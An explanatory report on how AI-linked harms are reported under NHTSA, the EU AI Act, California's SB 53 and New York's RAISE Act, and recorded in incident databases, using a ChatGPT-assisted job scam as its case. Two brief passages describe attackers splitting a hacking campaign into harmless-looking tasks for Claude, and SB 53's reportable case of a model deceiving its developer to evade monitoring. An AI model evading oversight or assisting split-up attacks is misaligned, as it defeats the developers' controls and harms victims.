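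Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking, and found that language models were already widely used. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust, while the other 13% included the senior staff who persuaded victims to invest. AI could therefore account for most of the conversation in a case and none of the final demand for money. A but-for test can still connect the AI to the loss, because the victim would not have paid without that trust, but CSET's requirement of a direct link may not be met.

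These interviews also suggest that as more scam operations adopt AI, investigators will have fewer human-only scams to compare against when estimating how many people would have been deceived without AI. Researchers can still make that comparison in an experiment.

### A time window instead of a causal test

NHTSA's approach avoids these estimates. The current order took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays attentive. It mainly requires reports of crashes on public roads in which the automation was on within the 30-second window and somebody was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was hit, or an airbag went off. For automated driving systems, a crash after which any vehicle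 needs towing also counts. An attempt to switch the automation on counts as having it on, even if the car rejects the attempt.

The strongest argument for the window is that a company can apply it from the vehicle's records before anybody knows why the crash happened. A causal test requires the result of an investigation before the investigation can start. It also leaves the first judgment to the manufacturer, which holds most of the evidence and has the most to lose. If the automation hands control back two seconds before a collision, the manufacturer could argue under a causal test that the driver was steering, but the window would still require it to report the crash.

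NHTSA's older early-warning system used a narrower rule, under which some manufacturers had to report deaths and injuries only when a third party claimed or alleged a defect. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), that system did not provide adequate information to identify defects in driving automation, partly because the reports did not show which vehicles had it. The agency looks for patterns across many crashes, which a single company cannot see when it decides whether its system caused one crash.

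The drawback is that many reports will lead nowhere. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates, which will take companies 19,208 hours and cost them about $2.4 million in labour. Screening them will take its own staff about 6,600 hours and cost roughly $0.7 million. It estimates that three-quarters of the reports will need only 15 minutes' review. Even if all of those were useless, the total cost would be only about $1,300 for each remaining report, which is cheap for an early sign of a defect that could affect thousands of cars. That figure excludes the cost of any investigation that follows.

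NHTSA has reduced the reporting burden without returning to a causal test. Companies no longer have to report a minor crash in which another vehicle hit a stationary or moving automated car, unless it meets one of the other criteria, such as expected damage above $1,000. The agency also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, because the duplicates had "little investigative value". Both changes rely on facts that are easy to check. In 2026 the agency received fourteen comments, many proposing changes, and kept the order as it was.

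Causation still matters somewhat under NHTSA's order, because a car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. When an automated car brakes sharply and the driver behind swerves into a wall, the automated car counts as involved if it contributed to the crash or somebody alleges that it did. The order's time window before a crash also misses some cases, such as automation that switches off 40 seconds beforehand and leaves a drowsy driver in charge. A mechanical rule doesn't guarantee accurate reports either. NHTSA found that companies had confused automated driving systems with Level 2 assistance under earlier versions of the order.

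A window measured in seconds suits car crashes, which are sudden and happen with the automation either on or off, but it would not work for scams. Romance-baiting takes weeks or months, and a window that long would cover almost anyone who had used a chatbot for any purpose before losing money. Contact with AI output is a better test for scams than time. A rule could require a report when scammers sent the victim something that an AI system had written, translated or spoken, and the victim then lost more than a set amount. The opening text in Wrong Number would meet the first condition, but the scammer's use of AI to plan lunch would not.

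Such a rule would still cover cases where the AI text made no difference, and providers could apply it only after learning of a loss from a victim, the police or another company. But it would rely on facts that a victim's phone and a provider's logs can establish together. The investigator could later use the but-for test to decide what the report should conclude about AI's role, with better evidence than any company has when it first hears of the scam.

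## Work out who must report and to which authority

Even when AI has clearly contributed to a harm, a report is compulsory only if a law covers both that kind of AI and that kind of harm. That law also determines which company must file the report. The EU has two reporting duties, one for high-risk AI systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York have a narrower duty aimed at catastrophes. Wrong Number would probably fall outside all of them, even if every victim had lived in France or California.

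### The harms that count in the EU

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of four kinds of harm. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 sets thresholds for these harms, some of them stricter than the Act's wording.

| Harm | Threshold in the draft | Longest time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Death | None needed | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | For example, a stay in hospital, or a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities | 15 days |
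| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible, such as the loss of records that nobody can reconstruct | 2 days |
| Breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | Significant interference with rights, on a large scale | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property | The thing can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price | 15 days |
| Serious harm to the environment | Lasting or widespread damage; the list of examples is unfinished | 15 days |

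The Act doesn't require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious. The Commission adds that condition because Article 73 concerns only serious incidents.

The property threshold is easier to apply to a damaged car than to a stolen deposit, because money has no purchase price. The Commission also asks providers to consider the effect on a person's livelihood, so the loss of someone's life savings could qualify. A payment of £20 or a few hundred dollars, as in Wrong Number, almost certainly would not.

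### Providers and deployers

The provider of a high-risk system reports to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know the location, it reports in the country where the deployer has its place of business. The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider without the full facts should send an incomplete report first.

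The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, for instance by updating the software or changing the log files. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

A deployer who identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission reads "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. A hospital could therefore have to report on software whose logs and technical documentation it has never seen.

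This arrangement depends on the deployer being honest. In Wrong Number, the deployers were the scammers, so they would not have notified OpenAI of their own fraud.

The Act also sets a two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement", which includes the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three EU countries at once. The Commission's position is that the event must first qualify as a serious incident, and Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. So a scam network's many small frauds don't become reportable just because they cross borders.

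### When the duty takes effect

In practice, nobody has to file an Article 73 report yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

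The amendment delayed incident reporting indirectly, by postponing only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the test for whether a system is high-risk and most of the duties that follow. Article 73, which sets the reporting duty, is in another chapter, and an online edition of the EU AI Act still gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But a duty for providers of high-risk systems cannot apply until the classification rules do. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, accordingly gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting.

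If a company put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool sold in 2026 and never redesigned could therefore wrongly reject applicants in 2029 without anyone having to report it under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The European Commission has not adopted final guidance on Article 73. It took comments on its draft until 7 November 2025, and Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendment. Parts of the draft no longer match the law. The draft names machinery among the products whose makers must report under Article 73, but the amendment moved machinery to the group of products that the Act regulates mainly through other legislation. The Commission must now write equivalent duties into the machinery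 rules by August 2028. The draft also directs every report to a national authority, which is no longer correct.

### Reports about general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

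There is an awkward join between this duty and the definition. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI *systems*, while Article 55 concerns *models*. The Commission acknowledges the problem and relies on its guidelines for general-purpose models and the voluntary Code of Practice to fill the gap. It has also published a reporting template for these providers. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, gives the deadlines:

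| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Providers then update the report every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. They may report similar incidents together if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

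If another company builds an app on the model, the model's provider must still report under Article 55. The app's maker has no duty under that article, and must report under Article 73 only if the app is high-risk.

### How the boundary decides which authority receives the report

Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and systems that "constitute or that are integrated into" a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission gives platforms and search engines this "very large" status under the Digital Services Act (DSA) when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

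Article 75(1a) sends serious incident reports about high-risk systems in either group to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The deadlines stay the same. An investigator therefore has to know who made the model, who built the system around it and where people use it. Software that screens job applicants shows the effect, because recruitment is one of the high-risk uses:

| Arrangement | Who receives the provider's report |
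|---|---|
| OpenAI sells a screening tool built on its own model | AI Office |
| A recruitment firm builds the same tool on OpenAI's model | National authority |
| The recruitment firm's tool runs inside LinkedIn, a designated platform | AI Office |

The rejected applicant might see the same screen in all three cases. The amendment thus gives legal effect to the boundaries between model, app and platform, even though the Act still does not fully define where a system ends.

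The rule for systems from a single provider has exceptions. National authorities keep control of AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice. They also keep control of certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. These exceptions don't apply to systems on designated platforms.

The Office's exclusive role also covers deployers, but only those that are the provider or belong to its group. A French employer using OpenAI's screening tool would remain under French supervision, while OpenAI would report to the AI Office. The Office must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which for OpenAI would presumably be Ireland. Paragraph 1a doesn't require the Office to inform the country where the harm happened,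 so the French authority might depend on the employer to notify it.

Putting platform and AI supervision in the Commission should make it easier to trace an incident that involves both. But according to the regulation's recitals, officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so an AI incident report won't automatically become evidence in a platform investigation.

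### Which services are designated

The European Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November 2026, includes three from the Wrong Number chain: ChatGPT (159.1 million monthly users in the EU), TikTok (135.9 million) and WhatsApp (51.7 million). Telegram is not on the list.

WhatsApp's designation covers only part of the app. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) classes Channels, which broadcasts updates to a wide audience, as an online platform. It explicitly excludes private messaging, which the scammers in Wrong Number used.

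The amended Article 75 doesn't settle who receives incident reports about an AI bot in the excluded part. Suppose a recruitment firm runs a bot, built on another company's model, that screens applicants in private WhatsApp chats. The firm reports a serious incident to the AI Office if "integrated into" refers to WhatsApp as a whole, and to a national authority if it refers only to the part that qualifies as a platform. The second reading is better, because Article 75 takes the idea of a designated platform from the DSA, which leaves private messaging out. A firm in doubt should report to both, since the deadline still applies while the question is open.

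ChatGPT raises a similar question about searching and chatting. The European Commission's August 2026 press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as an AI system and a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the figure of 159.1 million users covers only its search function and that most people mainly experience ChatGPT as a chat. They think the designation doesn't separate search from chat, and they compare it with Snapchat's. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, which looks more like a reason to separate ChatGPT's two functions.

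How the Commission divides up ChatGPT's functions rarely matters for incident reports. OpenAI makes both the model and the service, so the AI Office supervises ChatGPT under the rule for single providers either way.

Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source who compared ChatGPT to a search engine. The source said the conclusion on designation would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

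Designation requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Designation doesn't itself create a duty to report individual AI incidents.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", the four kinds of event described at the start, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

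One kind of critical safety incident requires no harm. A developer must report that its model deceived it to get around controls or monitoring if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU's Article 73 has no equivalent because its definition depends on harm that has already happened.

In other respects California requires less. The theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident there only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas the EU's arrangements for general-purpose models call for a report within five days even if nobody is hurt.

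An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied reports to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars in damage. The final version uses California's definition instead. In both states, many small frauds don't qualify just because their combined losses are large, since California's threshold for catastrophic damage applies to a single event.

### Wrong Number under each law

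The table assumes that the scam reached victims in the EU and the United States, and that the model inside ChatGPT was both a systemic-risk model and a frontier model.

| Law | Who would report | Is a report due? | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | OpenAI, as provider of ChatGPT | No | ChatGPT was not a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | OpenAI, as provider of the model | Probably not | No known loss was large enough |
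| California's SB 53 | OpenAI, as frontier developer | No | No death, injury or catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | OpenAI, as frontier developer | No | Same definition as California |
| Digital Services Act | OpenAI, Meta and TikTok | No individual report | The duty is to assess systemic risks |

Wrong Number used fake job offers, and recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. But whether a system is high-risk depends on its provider's intended purpose, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant. If a deployer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the Act treats that deployer as the new provider. So even if this use of ChatGPT counted as high-risk, the duty to report would pass from OpenAI to the scam centre.

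Article 55 comes closest to requiring a report. Suppose a French victim loses her life savings, and the police show OpenAI that the scammers used ChatGPT to translate every message they sent her. The loss could count as serious harm to property because it destroys her livelihood. OpenAI would have to use the tests already described to decide whether the translations indirectly caused the loss. If they did, it would have 15 days to tell the AI Office.

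If 500 victims lose £300 each, the same reasoning doesn't make any of their losses reportable, even though the £150,000 total could easily exceed the savings of the single victim whose case is reportable. Grouping similar incidents doesn't help, because it only lets a provider put several serious incidents in one report. It doesn't turn many small losses into a serious one.

Whether Article 55 applies also depends on which tool the scammers used. If they had translated the messages with a small model that poses no systemic risk, the article would not apply, however much money the victims lost.

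### Reports for the other links

A link that contains no AI may still have its own reporting duty. These duties mostly come from cybersecurity and data protection laws and arise when something goes wrong with data or a service. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers operators in important sectors, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. In Wrong Number, the phone networks and messaging apps delivered the messages as usual and the victims sent the money themselves, so nothing in OpenAI's or Meta's account points to such an incident.

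Small changes to the scam would produce a report:

- **Stolen phone numbers.** If the scammers took their list of targets from a company's customer database, that company may have to report a personal data breach under Article 33 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR.
- **A break-in at the payment service.** A financial company must report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA.
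- **Disruption of a network.** An operator under NIS2 has to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that.
- **A security flaw in an app.** Its maker may have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes.

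The person compiling the incident record should check these duties separately for each link, because they fall on different companies and one company's report doesn't fulfil another's duty. The deadlines can also be much shorter than the AI Act's.

When an Annex III system is itself subject to equivalent reporting rules, Article 73(9) of the AI Act limits reports under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights. Under the draft guidance, a bank would report a failure in its credit-scoring system to the financial authorities under DORA. If the same system used postcodes in a way that rejected applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods, the bank would have to report that under Article 73.

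The draft is imprecise about whose duty this replaces. It refers to credit-scoring systems that "are considered financial entities", but software can't be a financial entity. DORA binds the bank, while Article 73 binds the provider, which may be a separate software company. If the bank's duty replaces the software company's, the company that knows most about the failure no longer has to report it. The Commission has promised to explain how the regimes fit together, and it should settle this point first.

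### What the filter leaves out

The Commission argues that without its narrow thresholds, authorities would receive information about incidents that don't require their action or awareness. This is a reasonable concern for an office that must respond within seven days. If every fraud involving a chatbot led to a report, officials would spend most of their time on cases that the police could handle better.

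Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* argues that a filter designed for single events misses harm that accumulates. In its example, a state-linked group carried out a hacking campaign by dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude. No single task would clearly be reportable under the draft. The article recommends that the guidance explicitly include cumulative, systemic and non-physical harms.

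Wrong Number follows the same pattern, because each translation looked innocent and each known loss was modest. Under current rules, authorities would learn of it only through complaints, the police or reports that OpenAI publishes voluntarily and could stop publishing.

Providers could send the AI Office a summary every few months of the misuse they have found, with the number of operations, the countries they targeted and any known losses. OpenAI already collects much of this information for its public reports, so the extra cost should be small. The summaries would let officials notice patterns while keeping the filter for urgent cases. Widening the definition of a serious incident would instead apply a 15-day deadline to events that nobody can investigate in 15 days.

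The DSA could supply some of the missing information. OpenAI's risk assessments will have to consider illegal content, and approved researchers will be able to request data about systemic risks. But Vermeulen and Lemoine leave open whether those duties cover the chat function. They think it could count as a "related system" of the search engine, which OpenAI would then have to assess too. If it doesn't, the assessment could leave out the part of ChatGPT that the Wrong Number scammers used, because translating their messages requires no web search.

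## Record the event in an incident database

Wrong Number would probably not have triggered a mandatory report anywhere, so a public database is the most likely place for a lasting record of it. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and its editors write up each event. CSET and MIT classify those incidents by the harm involved. The OECD's separate monitor uses software to find incidents in the news. The schemes differ over which links belong in a record and how many incidents to count for one operation, so their statistics differ.

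### What goes into an AI Incident Database record

The database separates its sources from its own conclusions. A report is a source document, such as a news article or court filing. An incident ID is the editors' short account of one event, and they attach every report about that event to it. For Wrong Number, OpenAI's case study and Meta's post two months later would be two reports under the same incident ID. The editors would add a later lawsuit or fine to that ID instead of creating a new incident.

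In version 2 of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor define an AI system as the "technical or sociotechnical arrangement" in which AI capabilities play a meaningful role. The arrangement can include interfaces, databases, human operators and an organisation's workflows. On its own, this definition would put the Wrong Number scammers inside the AI system, but the record separates the people from the technology, using four fields for who built the system, who used it, who suffered and which systems took part. An editor following the guide could fill in the record like this:

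| Field | What belongs there | Entry for Wrong Number |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever built, trained or supplied the AI technology | OpenAI; large language model developers |
| Deployer | Whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used it in the event | Scammers |
| Harmed or nearly harmed parties | People, institutions or interests that suffered | Targets of scams; financial scam victims |
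| Implicated systems | Products, models, platforms and other systems that took part | ChatGPT; large language models; chatbots; SMS; WhatsApp; Telegram; messaging apps; TikTok |
| Incident date | The date of the harmful event, or the best documented substitute | 1 June 2025, when OpenAI published its case study |
| Editor's note | Anything that a later editor could not easily work out | Nobody has published the date of the first text message |

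Most fields pair a name, which makes the record exact, with a broader class that lets researchers compare it with other records. If nobody knows the name, editors enter an informative class, such as "scammers", and avoid tags like "Unknown Actor". They must not guess the developer from a text's style or a product's popularity. TikTok is harder to classify than WhatsApp because it showed the videos that targets had to like but carried none of the scammers' messages.

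A messaging service that carried a campaign is an implicated system, but it is a deployer only if it operated the relevant AI or played a material part in implementing it. Atherton and McGregor give this rule for influence operations. They also ask editors to identify the delivery platform in scams, and existing scam records follow the same practice. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Messaging apps* page includes a fraud against the Italian private bank Fideuram, in which scammers impersonated a chief executive on WhatsApp and allegedly used a lawyer's cloned voice to confirm the request. The bank transferred about €95 million. Editors entered WhatsApp as an implicated system and did not list its owner, Meta, as a deployer.

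Meta does appear as a deployer in another record on the same page. In November 2026 a Meta employee said that the company's AI assistant, Muse, had reminded her to reply to a private message on Signal, a rival messaging app. Meta built and ran the assistant, so the editors listed Meta as both developer and deployer. In both records Meta's role depends on what it did with the AI, and owning an app involved in the incident doesn't make it a deployer.

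The rule is less clear for the company behind a chatbot. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), about a scam compound in Myanmar, the editors list OpenAI and Google as developers and the compound's operators as deployers. Read literally, "operated" would make OpenAI both developer and deployer in Wrong Number, because it operates ChatGPT. The editors' narrower reading is sensible, because otherwise every misuse of a public chatbot would count against its maker twice, but the guide should state it explicitly.

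The name of the fourth field can also mislead. Atherton and McGregor include social platforms, transit systems and other technology without AI among implicated systems, but the public page for Incident 1588 labels the list "Alleged implicated AI systems". A reader who finds WhatsApp under that label could reasonably conclude that the editors classified message delivery as AI.

The fields don't preserve the order of events or what each system did, and the description has little room for this because editors aim for one paragraph of about 500 characters. The database does keep the full text of reports, so anyone who has reconstructed a whole chain of events should publish the list at a stable web address and submit it as a report.

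### How many incidents one operation makes

The number of incidents to record depends on what the sources document. Atherton and McGregor let editors treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but generally prefer separate incidents when there is independent evidence of distinct victims, dates, countries or methods. An editor may record both the campaign and one event within it, if that event has its own date, victim or consequence and would be useful to find separately. Editors then link the two as related incidents. They should not create a record for every post or payment.

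On the present evidence, Wrong Number is one campaign. OpenAI connected the conversations through the recurring names of supposed employers, including an advertising agency and a scooter-rental company, and it doesn't document any individual loss. The targets probably lived in several countries, since the scammers wrote in Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole as well as English. If a newspaper later reported that a nurse in Leeds had lost £6,000 to the scooter scheme, her case would merit its own record beside the campaign's, and a researcher who added up the two would count her loss twice.

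A variant is a separate event involving the same AI system, with substantially similar causes and harm. The database groups variants under the first incident of their kind. Editors therefore need to know which system was involved in each event. If they don't know it for one of the events, the guide recommends linking the two as related incidents.

OpenAI's October 2025 case study on scam networks describes several events that raise this question. One Cambodian operation used ChatGPT to write text messages, sent them in bulk to American phone numbers and invited people to WhatsApp groups. In these groups, about half a dozen accounts discussed investments with one another, and the scammers had written all of their messages. Like Wrong Number, the event involved ChatGPT and financial harm, so it could be recorded as a variant. But Wrong Number paid people for TikTok likes instead of staging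 a conversation among investors, and its targets lived in a different country. Recording a new incident is better because it keeps those differences visible.

The same case study describes a Nigerian investment scheme, a second Cambodian operation that invented biographies for fake experts, and a centre in Myanmar. A database could therefore record four incidents from this one source, if there is evidence that each operation had a real target. The Myanmar centre also used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory beds, which would not count as an incident by itself.

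A network can also run several scams. The operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2026, after a lead from WhatsApp, combined investment, romance and gambling schemes with police impersonation. The guide supports recording this as one incident if the schemes had the same operators and objectives, or as four if their operational chains were materially different.

| What the sources document | Result under the guide |
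|---|---|
| One network and its methods, without individual victims | One campaign incident |
| The same network, and one victim with a date and a loss | Two related incidents |
| A second network using the same chatbot in much the same way | A variant, or a new incident if merging them would hide important differences |
| A regional total for all scams that may have used AI | An issue, which is the database's term for a hazard not yet tied to an event |

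The last row covers the United Nations figure that the OECD's monitor recorded as a single $88 billion incident. The AI Incident Database's rules would exclude such a figure from its incident count.

### CSET's four elements

CSET applies a stricter test to incidents already in the database. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, AI harm has four elements: an AI system, a harm event or harm issue, an entity that suffered it, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Two annotators classify each incident independently, other staff review their work, and CSET checks a random selection before publication.

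For Wrong Number, three elements are straightforward. ChatGPT is an AI system, some people lost money, and those people could in principle be identified, which is enough even if nobody has published their names. The direct link is doubtful, and "maybe" was a reasonable answer for that element.

CSET's field descriptions, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, also cover details that the four main fields omit. An annotator would record text as the input and human language technologies as the application. The autonomy level is the lowest of three, because a scammer chose whether to send ChatGPT's translation. The harm was intentional, and the event involved scam messages, which CSET classes as detrimental content. None of the descriptions mentions a delivery platform, so WhatsApp and Telegram could appear only in an annotator's notes.

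Annotators answer "maybe" for two reasons. They may be unable to tell an AI system from an automated system or one based on expert rules, or the connection to the harm may be unclear, possibly only because nobody has the logs. More evidence could resolve the second doubt but might not resolve the first. Later researchers can't tell from the answer alone which doubt an annotator had, so annotators should explain it in the free-text notes.

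The stricter definition changes the results considerably. In CSET's chart of incidents by sector, information and communication falls from 82 incidents to 59 once the four elements apply. The effect varies from one sector to another:

| Sector | All annotated incidents | Meeting CSET's definition of AI harm | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
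| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Financial and insurance activities | 7 | 4 | 57% |

Entertainment ranks second among all incidents, but transport overtakes it among those that meet the definition. A claim about which sector has the second-largest AI problem therefore depends on a definition that a reader of the chart may never have seen. The figures are also small, with 268 entries in the whole chart before the definition is applied and 174 after. The number of incidents may be lower still, because one incident can have several sectors.

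CSET doesn't report with these charts how often its two annotators agreed before the review. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much of the drop from 82 to 59 would remain with a different pair of annotators. The percentage alone wouldn't be enough, because annotators can agree by chance. Two annotators who each answered "yes" to a random 80% of incidents and "no" to the rest would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If real annotators with the same shares of "yes" and "no" answers agreed on 75% of incidents, their agreement would be only (75 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 22% of the way from chance to perfect. This measure is called Cohen's kappa, and CSET could report it for each field.

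### Classification by software, and a wider scope

The OECD's monitor has no human editor writing up each event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it has worked since November 2024:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The monitor takes the events that involve AI.
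2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated.
3. The models label each article in the event separately. If the articles disagree, the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, which the software chooses by the standing of the outlets.
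5. The software compares the new summary with the ten most similar existing ones, and o3-mini decides whether they describe the same event.

The software adds articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD warns that it is likely to treat later articles as a separate event, so coverage of a trial would probably be recorded separately from the harm that led to it.

The OECD also gives two figures for the monitor's output. One is around 10 incidents or hazards a day, out of about 1,000 AI events, and the other is an average of 30 a day. Over a year, these come to about 3,650 and 10,950 records. Researchers should download the records and count them before using either figure.

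The monitor takes some of its fields, such as country, industry and affected stakeholders, from the OECD's 2025 common reporting framework. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents under that framework. This could fill an important gap, because the framework covers cases in which several systems interacted, while entries that software builds from news reports include this only if journalists mentioned it.

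MIT's tracker uses reports from the AI Incident Database. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, Arcola AI built and runs a language-model pipeline that rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories come from CSET, and the tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a count of incidents rated in a category is not a count of people harmed in that way. MIT says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but it gives no figure and refers to a forthcoming article. The ratings could still be unreliable if human experts often disagree.

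The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository has a wider scope. It covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so its editors don't need to establish whether a fraud check learned from data or followed a list that an employee typed. Both the model that scored a deposit and the program that released the deposit because the score was below 80 would be in scope. This suits research on automated decisions in general, but the repository's totals aren't comparable with those of a database limited to incidents involving AI.

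Applied to Wrong Number, the three schemes that classify AI harm would produce roughly these results:

| Question | CSET | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What creates the entry? | An incident in the AI Incident Database | A group of news articles | An incident in the AI Incident Database |
| Who classifies it? | Two annotators and a reviewer | Language models | A language model |
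| How does ChatGPT appear? | AI system: yes | AI task: content generation | Only through the reports that the model reads |
| How do WhatsApp and Telegram appear? | In notes, if at all | In the summary, if the articles mention them | Only through the reports that the model reads |
| How close must the link to the harm be? | Direct, with "maybe" allowed | Direct or indirect | The scale rates severity, not causation |
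| How does the loss appear? | Tangible harm | Economic or property harm | A severity level in each category |

MIT's and CSET's results both depend on which events the AI Incident Database includes. If both find that a certain harm is common, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples would be.

### What five real records contain

These rules leave editors and software some discretion, so five records are compared here to see what they enter. Two cover the Fideuram fraud and the Myanmar compound. A third, on the AI Incident Database's *Targets of scams* page, concerns an Ontario retiree who reportedly lost nearly $1 million after a Facebook advertisement with a suspected deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, drew her into a cryptocurrency scheme.

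The other two are the robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 628*) and a fraud in Hong Kong (OECD, *Deepfake video call leads to $25M fraud*, 2024).

| Record | Platform | Website or payment service | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fideuram, cloned voice (Incident 1749) | WhatsApp; messaging apps | The bank, but as a harmed party | Classes only, such as voice cloning technology |
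| Myanmar scam compound (Incident 1588) | None | None | ChatGPT, Gemini and KT, a platform for running scam conversations |
| Carney advertisement (Incident 1532) | Facebook; Facebook advertising system | None | Classes only, such as deepfake technology |
| Biden robocall (Incident 628) | None | Not relevant | None; the developer is "Unknown" |
| Hong Kong video call (OECD) | None | None | None; the AI task is "content generation" |

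No record covers the whole chain. None of the records that name a platform also name a model. The one record that names models doesn't mention a messaging app, although the compound's workers targeted thousands of people online. Most records also leave out the payment step. One exception is on the AI Incident Database's *WhatsApp* page, where the tags for a Bolivian job scam with at least 19 victims include mobile banking apps as well as WhatsApp, Facebook and TikTok.

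The Myanmar record also shows how a boundary affects who gets named. The compound forced a trafficked man to hold conversations through KT, which also monitored his performance. The tags name OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind, which supplied general models, as developers. They list the maker of KT, the product that organised the fraud, only under the class "AI-assisted scam platform developers". They list the trafficked man, who did the typing, among the harmed parties and the people who ran the compound as the deployers.

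According to the description in the robocall record, investigators found that the political consultant Steve Kramer hired Paul Carpenter to create the fake voice, and that a company called Life Corporation distributed the calls. The entity fields in this old entry still list both the developer and the deployer as "Unknown". Under version 2, Kramer and Carpenter would be deployers, because the guide treats people who create synthetic media as users of the technology. "Voice cloning technology developers" could replace "Unknown" in the developer field. Life Corporation's calling system would be an implicated system, by analogy with the rule for messaging services.

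The record's 15 reports include an article on a 2025 FBI warning about a different campaign, which impersonated senior American officials. That campaign should have its own record, because it had different targets and took place a year later.

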